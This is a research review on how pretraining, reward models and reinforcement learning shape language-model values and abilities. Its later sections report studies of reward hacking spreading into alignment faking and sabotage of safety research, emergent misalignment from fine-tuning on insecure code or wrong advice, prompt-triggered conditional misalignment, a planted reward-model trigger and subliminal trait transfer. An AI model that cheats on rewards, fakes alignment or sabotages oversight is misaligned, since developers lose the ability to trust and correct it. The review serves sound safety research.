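The base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how similar the reward models' rankings were. It explained little more after the researchers controlled for the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. But three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five, and all the Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate with these ten models.

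### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by largely the same team, tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). Other lists cover five moral concerns. For each reward model, the team calculated the median rank of the words on each list.

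| Word list | Ranked higher as the best thing by | Ranked higher as the worst thing by |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
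| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |

The second question helps check whether a reward model's scores reflect values. If they reflect a high value placed on love, "love" should score high as the best thing and low as the worst. The results for agency, communion and care pass this test, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity don't, so they may only show that some words score high whatever the question.

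Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed moderately in agency and communion, by about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Both had more communion words than agency words, so Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

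### Turning two language models into a reward

To find out where the difference came from, the team looked at the language models behind the reward models. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists as answers to the same questions. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both results held for the pretrained and tuned versions.

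The team then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the formula behind DPO. Given any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that assign some probability to every answer, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. The implicit reward describes what training would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama, whether or not anyone does that training.

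In practice, the logarithm gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose one token rises from a probability of 5% under the first model to 60% under the second, while a meaningless token rises from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.5 for the first token and 9.2 for the second. The team therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. With $p$ and $q$ for the two probabilities, the score is

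$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The first token now scores 0.81 and the second almost zero. To check that this measure could detect a real change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original, using the same prompt format as in training, all ten words ranked at the top.

For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting symbol, and the second lowest was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

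The single tokens are sometimes hard to interpret, though. Several other tokens that Llama favoured, such as "Un", "Har" and "Friend", could begin "Unity", "Harmony" and "Friendship", which sound more like communion than agency. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) also reports that implicit reward models generalise less well than ordinary ones. The comparison therefore shows that the language models differ in the expected direction, but not how much of that difference a trained reward model would keep.

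### The same preference data on different base models

The team tested this by training their own reward models from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They trained one pair on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

With the Skywork preference data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then levelled off without closing. The data pushed both models towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

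The choice of dataset made little difference to the gap between Llama and Gemma, but more data reduced it. The team estimates that counteracting the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. UltraFeedback has 61,000 pairs, so a developer using a dataset of ordinary size might keep a good part of the inherited bias.

The amount also depends on the base model. Reward models built from Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the Llama-based ones at the largest amount of data. Another group's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group's training method was designed to preserve the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

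The controlled runs are good evidence that the starting model matters, but weaker evidence about why. Llama and Gemma differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, and both starting models had already been through their developers' post-training. The pretrained versions show the same pattern, so pretraining probably contributed, but the study doesn't measure how much. The team also trained the reward models with LoRA, and full training on the same comparisons might have removed more of the bias.

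Some biases don't seem to depend much on the base model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models built from Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. All five scored wrong answers higher when the answers sounded confident than when they began with an expression of doubt. A bias shared by such different models could come from the preference data, but their pretraining corpora may also have encouraged it. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models also tend to favour the political left, but nobody has traced that bias to either source.

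A developer may be able to remove some biases without collecting more preference data. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones. For a direction $p$ of length 1, they replaced the state $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes everything that lies along that direction. This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers. It worked less well for flattery and for a tendency to score answers by how closely they resembled a particular language model's style. They did not try it on agency and communion.

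### How the base model can act twice

If a developer builds both the language model and its reward model from the same family, the choice of family affects the result in two ways. Suppose a user asks for advice and there are two possible answers, one recommending independence ($F$) and one recommending staying close to family ($L$). At the optimum of preference optimisation, the odds between them satisfy

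$$\log\frac{\pi^*(F)}{\pi^*(L)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(F)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)} + \frac{r(F)-r(L)}{\beta}.$$

The language model's base affects the first term on the right, and the reward model's base affects the second. The figures in the next table are invented. The Gemma-based language model initially chooses $F$ 25% of the time, and the Llama-based one 50%. The Gemma-based reward model scores the two answers equally, while the Llama-based one scores $F$ 0.2 higher, so it predicts that raters would prefer $F$ 55% of the time. The preference labels are the same throughout.

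| Language model | Reward model | Share of $F$, $\beta = 0.5$ | Share of $F$, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based | Gemma-based | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-based | Gemma-based | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-based | Llama-based | 33% | 71% |
| Llama-based | Llama-based | 60% | 88% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, changing the reward model's base has a larger effect than changing the language model's base. Training the Gemma-based language model with the Llama-based reward model raises $F$ from 25% to 71%. A developer who saw this rise might credit the preference data, but the labels did not cause the difference between the two reward models. The effect of the preference stage therefore includes some effect of pretraining, and varying the preference data alone can't separate the two.

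Using a reward model from another family could offset some of the language model's bias, but Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the two models can make PPO less effective. With DPO, the base model affects the result only through the policy, unless another AI model generated the preference labels.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to study a different source of bias, the raters' state when they compare answers. It notes that the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured.

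### Does the bias reach the trained model?

There is still little evidence that the differences between reward models affect the behaviour of language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* claims that they do, but Christian and colleagues did not train a language model with any of the reward models. They base the claim on the tokens that the reward models score highest, since optimisation favours answers with high scores. But the KL penalty keeps a language model close to answers it would already give, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the penalty would interact with the reward models' biases.

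One-word answers are also an unusual test, because reward models mostly learn from full replies. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find longer replies with high scores. Some again contained "love" and "life", but many were ungrammatical strings with emojis that a language model would be unlikely to produce. The searches they described used a Gemma-based reward model, so the results don't show whether the difference from Llama also appears in longer replies.

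*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a bias that researchers planted. They trained a reward model to favour a particular kind of response when a document contained a trigger, then used it to train a language model. On two datasets, the bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the language model, which the researchers describe as 17–23% of the bias getting through. This percentage is hard to apply elsewhere because it compares a difference in reward with a change in behaviour, and the effect of a given reward difference depends on $\beta$ and the length of training.

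Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the trained language models themselves in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They further trained tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO. They then had each model choose what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with both datasets and both algorithms. The preference data shifted the weights but didn't make the two models converge.

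The PPO-trained models did converge on another measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. On a scale where 1 is purely informative, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7, while DPO left Qwen close to 1 and Llama lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is based on Llama 3. Sharing a reward model could explain the convergence, but PPO and DPO also differ in other ways. ArmoRM's training data also included parts of both preference datasets, so even if ArmoRM caused the convergence, the experiment can't show whether its base model or its preference data was responsible.

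## What can reinforcement learning change, and what does it leave in place?

RLVR and preference optimisation use similar algorithms, but RLVR can usually move a model further. Developers who use a reward model have to stop early or keep a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. RLVR uses a program to check results, which avoids this problem unless the model finds a way to exploit flaws in the program. Developers can therefore train for longer, and many weaken the KL penalty or drop it.

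Most of the evidence is about mathematics and coding, and it shows average influence. Studies of whether a model becomes dishonest or harmful come closer to showing the worst case, because the researchers deliberately used tasks with flawed rewards.

### What a model can learn from a checked answer

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplified language model used earlier to explain reward models, with one adjustable number per answer, the training signal for answer $y$ is

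$$\pi(y)\,(1-p)\ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct}, \qquad -\pi(y)\,p\ \text{ if } y \text{ is wrong}.$$

The signals for the correct answers add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem. This is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds. Real training also depends on which answers the model happens to produce. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. At 0.01%, that chance is 0.08%, so the model will almost never receive a reward.

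The signal also favours solutions that are already common. For two correct answers $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = (1-p)\,\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big),$$

so the more frequent one pulls ahead. Imagine a model that solves a problem in code 20% of the time and in words 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. By the time 99% of its answers are correct, it uses code 92% of the time and words 7%. The reward never distinguished between the two. With a KL penalty, the optimum would have kept them at two to one.

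### Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling?

The best-known argument that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

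$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

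The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, which the team trained with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The first two result columns cover similar problems that the team kept out of training. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Training steps | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
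| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The team found the same pattern in other models, and in coding and visual problems. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and an RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. With this many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the six clear cases among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, five included at least one solution with valid reasoning.

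Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, and that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their evidence for narrowing is weaker. After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed, and three of the six algorithms they tried matched or slightly beat the base model on the held-out problems. Pass@256 fell later, but this may be because they used so few training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only about 3 points on the held-out ones.

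SFT on another model's reasoning did expand what a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on answers by DeepSeek R1 did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. R1 is a much larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that SFT can create new abilities without a capable teacher.

### Replies to the ceiling argument

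Base models are hard to compare fairly with trained ones. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a base model predicts plausible text, such as a textbook passage that follows a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. So a base model's wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a right one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model given solved examples in its prompt before anyone claims a gain in reasoning. Yue and colleagues left such examples out, so some of the rise from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 may come from the model learning to treat the prompt as a question it should answer. That would support their view that the base model already had the ability.

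A stronger reply is that they mostly tested kinds of problems the base model had already seen often. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by running the whole training pipeline themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

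On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. These models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

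The team also tested whether a model could apply its arithmetic to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning worked even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting were only the simplest two-operation problems.

Midtraining on the 11-to-14-operation problems before reinforcement learning also helped, beating reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems with the same total compute budget. Using most of the budget for midtraining gave the best pass@1 on the moderately hard problems, while giving reinforcement learning a larger share worked better on the hardest ones.

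These results make a fixed ceiling hard to defend, at least for combining familiar steps into longer solutions. But the models were tiny and did only arithmetic. Failure at pass@128 also doesn't show that the base model completely lacked an ability, since it might have succeeded within a million attempts. The difference hardly matters to developers, who won't run a million attempts per question.

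Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of tasks.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to erase much of what a model knew before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, question by question. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a newly correct answer cancels out a forgotten one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning on a base model corrected many wrong answers in mathematics and logic, and caused low to moderate forgetting overall.

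### One format takes over

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) studied which of a model's existing habits reinforcement learning strengthens. The researchers pretrained small models on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers.

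A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass over the training problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

After reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the format in which the base model had been most accurate, but there were exceptions. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it was more accurate in TinyGSM's and settled on that. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining barely changed the base model's mix of formats, and the model was still more accurate in TinyGSM's, but reinforcement learning moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's instead. It ended up less accurate than the first model.

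A larger model, with 1 billion parameters and the same pretraining data, moved to ordinary language instead, although this was initially its rarest format and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. The simplified calculation above can't explain this, because it favors correct solutions that are already common. Perhaps the larger model could improve faster in ordinary language.

Besides selecting a format, reinforcement learning improved accuracy, even in a model pretrained only on TinyGSM. After training on grade-school problems, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly changed in any of the larger models, but pass@64 improved.

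A stronger KL penalty might preserve more variety. When Zhao and colleagues raised its weight from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some solutions in ordinary language, pass@64 stayed stable, and pass@1 was about the same. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@128 was much lower, while pass@1 was similar. The two groups used different models and tasks, and neither explains the disagreement.

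### Rewards that contain no information

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, it might sometimes improve a model even when the reward is meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that this happens with Qwen2.5-Math 7B. They trained the model with several rewards and measured its improvement on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Improvement in percentage points |
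|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Many studies had tested new training methods only on Qwen, and the researchers warn against this.

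Qwen often works through problems in Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the meaningless rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. But this increase can't account for the whole improvement. If accuracy within each type of answer stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is only about half of what the random reward produced.

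Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, which the 2026 ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Clipping takes effect once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, for example 20%, since the model wrote the answers. Past that limit, rewards can't push the probability further in the same direction, but they can still push it back. A token that starts at 10% reaches its upper limit at 12%, after which random rewards can only lower it. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can still fall to its lower limit of 72% and get pushed back up. On balance, training favours tokens that were already likely.

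*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two explanations. One is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The other explanation is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards, since random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family and the bias from clipping may be too small to matter.

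Results on newer test problems support the memory explanation. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers.

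All three explanations attribute the improvement to what the model had already learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of this earlier learning better by training two versions of OLMo 2 7B on the same answers and random rewards. One version came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Their results differed, so about 0.1% more training data, of a different kind, was enough to change how the model responded to reinforcement learning.

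### Repairing bad examples

While a useless reward can strengthen whatever the model already does, an accurate one can remove faults that SFT introduced. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested this with OLMo-2-1B and GSM8K. The researchers sorted a partly trained model's mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. They then inserted these mistakes into the example solutions and carried each one through to the end of the solution.

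They varied the type of mistake, its position (first or last equation), whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong, and the share of faulty examples, from 10% to 100%. These combinations, plus a set of correct examples, gave 361 versions of the SFT data. After SFT on each version, they trained the model with GRPO on the original problems, rewarding correct answers. The table shows the share of test problems that a model solved in at least one of two attempts.

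| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Only faulty examples, average | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with false sums | Not reported | 69.3% |
| None | No SFT | 35.0% |

Reinforcement learning removed almost all the damage. The worst SFT data had lowered the model's score by 43.6 points right after SFT, but no version finished more than 1.8 points below the one trained on correct examples. But the reward could detect these faults, because multiplying instead of dividing usually gives the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning on mathematics would remove a bad trait that doesn't affect the answers.

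The model still benefited from some SFT, even when an example contained the false sum 655 + 115 = 26. Part of this benefit comes from strict grading, which counted an answer only if it ended with a particular marker. With 32 attempts instead of two, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 percentage points behind the others. It could often solve the problems, but less reliably in the required form.

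The researchers also report that a model's score after SFT did not predict its score after GRPO. The scores after GRPO were almost the same for all 361 versions, so there was little variation to predict.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns reward hacking, or getting a high reward by cheating. They used synthetic documents or the prompt to tell a pretrained Anthropic model about ways to cheat on coding tasks. One was to end a program with a success signal before the tests could fail. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

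The model learned to cheat, and it also pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful aims of its own. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. None of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage or deception of this kind.

Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did changing the prompt during reinforcement learning to say that cheating was acceptable. With that prompt, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

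The reward and the cheating were nearly the same with both framings, so the reward alone can't explain how far the misbehaviour spread. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining data to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat broke this association. If so, reinforcement learning made the model cheat, while pretraining influenced which other bad behaviour came with the cheating. In an earlier Anthropic experiment with documents about cheating, simple post-training removed most of the documents' effect, whereas here the reward kept reinforcing the cheating.

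The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and told the model how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what training on flawed tasks can do than of what it usually does. A model that never tries a trick can't get rewarded for it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had prepared it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Earlier training therefore also affects whether a flaw in the reward does any harm.

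Developers can make some flaws harder to exploit by checking more than the final result. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems longer than those in training.

### When reinforcement learning overrides earlier stages

Reinforcement learning can override earlier training when the reward depends on the behaviour and the model already departs from that behaviour often enough for the reward to take effect. Wrong arithmetic met both conditions in OLMo-2-1B. An unfamiliar setting that made up 0.1% of pretraining did not meet the second in the models Zhang and colleagues trained.

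Reinforcement learning may not change a trait that doesn't affect the reward, but the trait can also change alongside behaviour that does, for example when a model learns to cheat. The effect on values is therefore hard to predict from the reward alone. In OpenAI's midtraining test, further reinforcement learning improved results on most chat evaluations more than training on documents about alignment did, while Gemini's safety-related behaviour hardly changed in the stages after SFT.

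Many of the experiments are also small by current standards. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps and limit their conclusion about existing abilities to the amount of computing power used for open models. Each GRPO run on the faulty examples took about three hours on one processor. Even R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining its base model, and that share has grown in more recent models. Longer training on more varied tasks gives a model more chances to find both rare solutions and flaws in the reward.

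## Can a small fault in one component decide the outcome?

Comparisons of ordinary datasets are weak evidence of worst-case influence, because few of these comparisons include a dataset with a serious fault. Suppose 1% of the preference datasets a team might use have a defect that ruins a model's safety. A study of 14 datasets, as many as Ivison and colleagues compared, would then have only a 13% chance of including a defective one. Researchers can also miss a fault in a dataset they do study. Ivison and colleagues would have missed the harm from the Chatbot Arena data without their safety tests.

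Researchers study faults by introducing them deliberately or by investigating models that have already gone wrong. Either approach can show how much damage a fault does, but not how common such faults are.

### Insecure code in the example answers

The best-known planted fault is in SFT data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The team called this *emergent misalignment*.

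*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model misaligned on ordinary questions, so the flawed code can't explain the change by itself. The original team suggested that the educational requests gave the assistant an innocent reason to write such code.

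The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong ones, so removing only the obvious errors might not prevent misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misaligned.

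Results for open models vary widely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

But when Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open models on insecure code in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the average rate on those questions rounded to zero. They used a tenth of the learning rate that Vetter and colleagues did. The lower learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because training on bad financial advice still produced a rate of 18% in their experiments.

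Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 10% to 55% gives a score of 0.5. Averaged over 13 harmful datasets, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual architecture, which left much of the network untouched by the fine-tuning method.

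Even where training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, it made the models more discriminatory on average, so those questions can miss an effect of the training.

### Why would narrow training spread?

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on faulty examples makes it imitate a bad one. To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

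A simplified calculation shows how several thousand weak hints could be enough to select a character. Suppose the model starts with odds of one to a million that the assistant is malicious, and each example multiplies those odds by a factor $k$. After 6,000 examples, the odds are

$$10^{-6} \times k^{6000}.$$

The odds become even when $k$ is about 1.0023, meaning each insecure answer is only 0.23% more likely from a malicious assistant than from a harmless one. When the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so $k$ stays near 1 and the odds hardly change. This calculation simplifies real training. With a slightly larger $k$, it predicts a model that is almost always malicious, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmless answers most of the time.

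Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in open models, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. The misalignment therefore depended on either the form of an assistant's answer or something in the way models write, as well as on the bad content.

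*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. One result from Wang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. They repeated the SFT experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. That version presumably had much less alignment to erode, although it may have learned some good behaviour from its other training.

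*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a third explanation, that learning to be bad in general fits the training data better and more stably than learning to be bad at one task. This explanation and the persona explanation could both be true, since a general character may be the simplest way for the model to fit the examples. Researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data, so the results are hard to compare.

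### Repairs that leave part of the fault

Wang and colleagues used only 200 good examples to remove emergent misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as measured by ordinary test questions. Those questions may have missed some misalignment, because Dubiński and colleagues found that it can remain on prompts that resemble the faulty data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and good chat answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for that model and 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

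Another dataset contained 6,000 recipes, in which fish dishes included a poison and other dishes were safe. After training on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, which is still about ten times the rate without it. The control data also look less harmless on this kind of test. When the questions came with a similar classroom explanation, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

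### Traits in data that never mention them

A careful reader could have found the fault in the data in these experiments, but there may be nothing recognisable to find in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic test. A teacher model gets a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves owls, then continues short sequences of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student model on these sequences, without the system prompt. The student then names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

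Cloud and colleagues filtered out explicit references to the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they also found the effect with code and reasoning traces. Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which a student model became misaligned.

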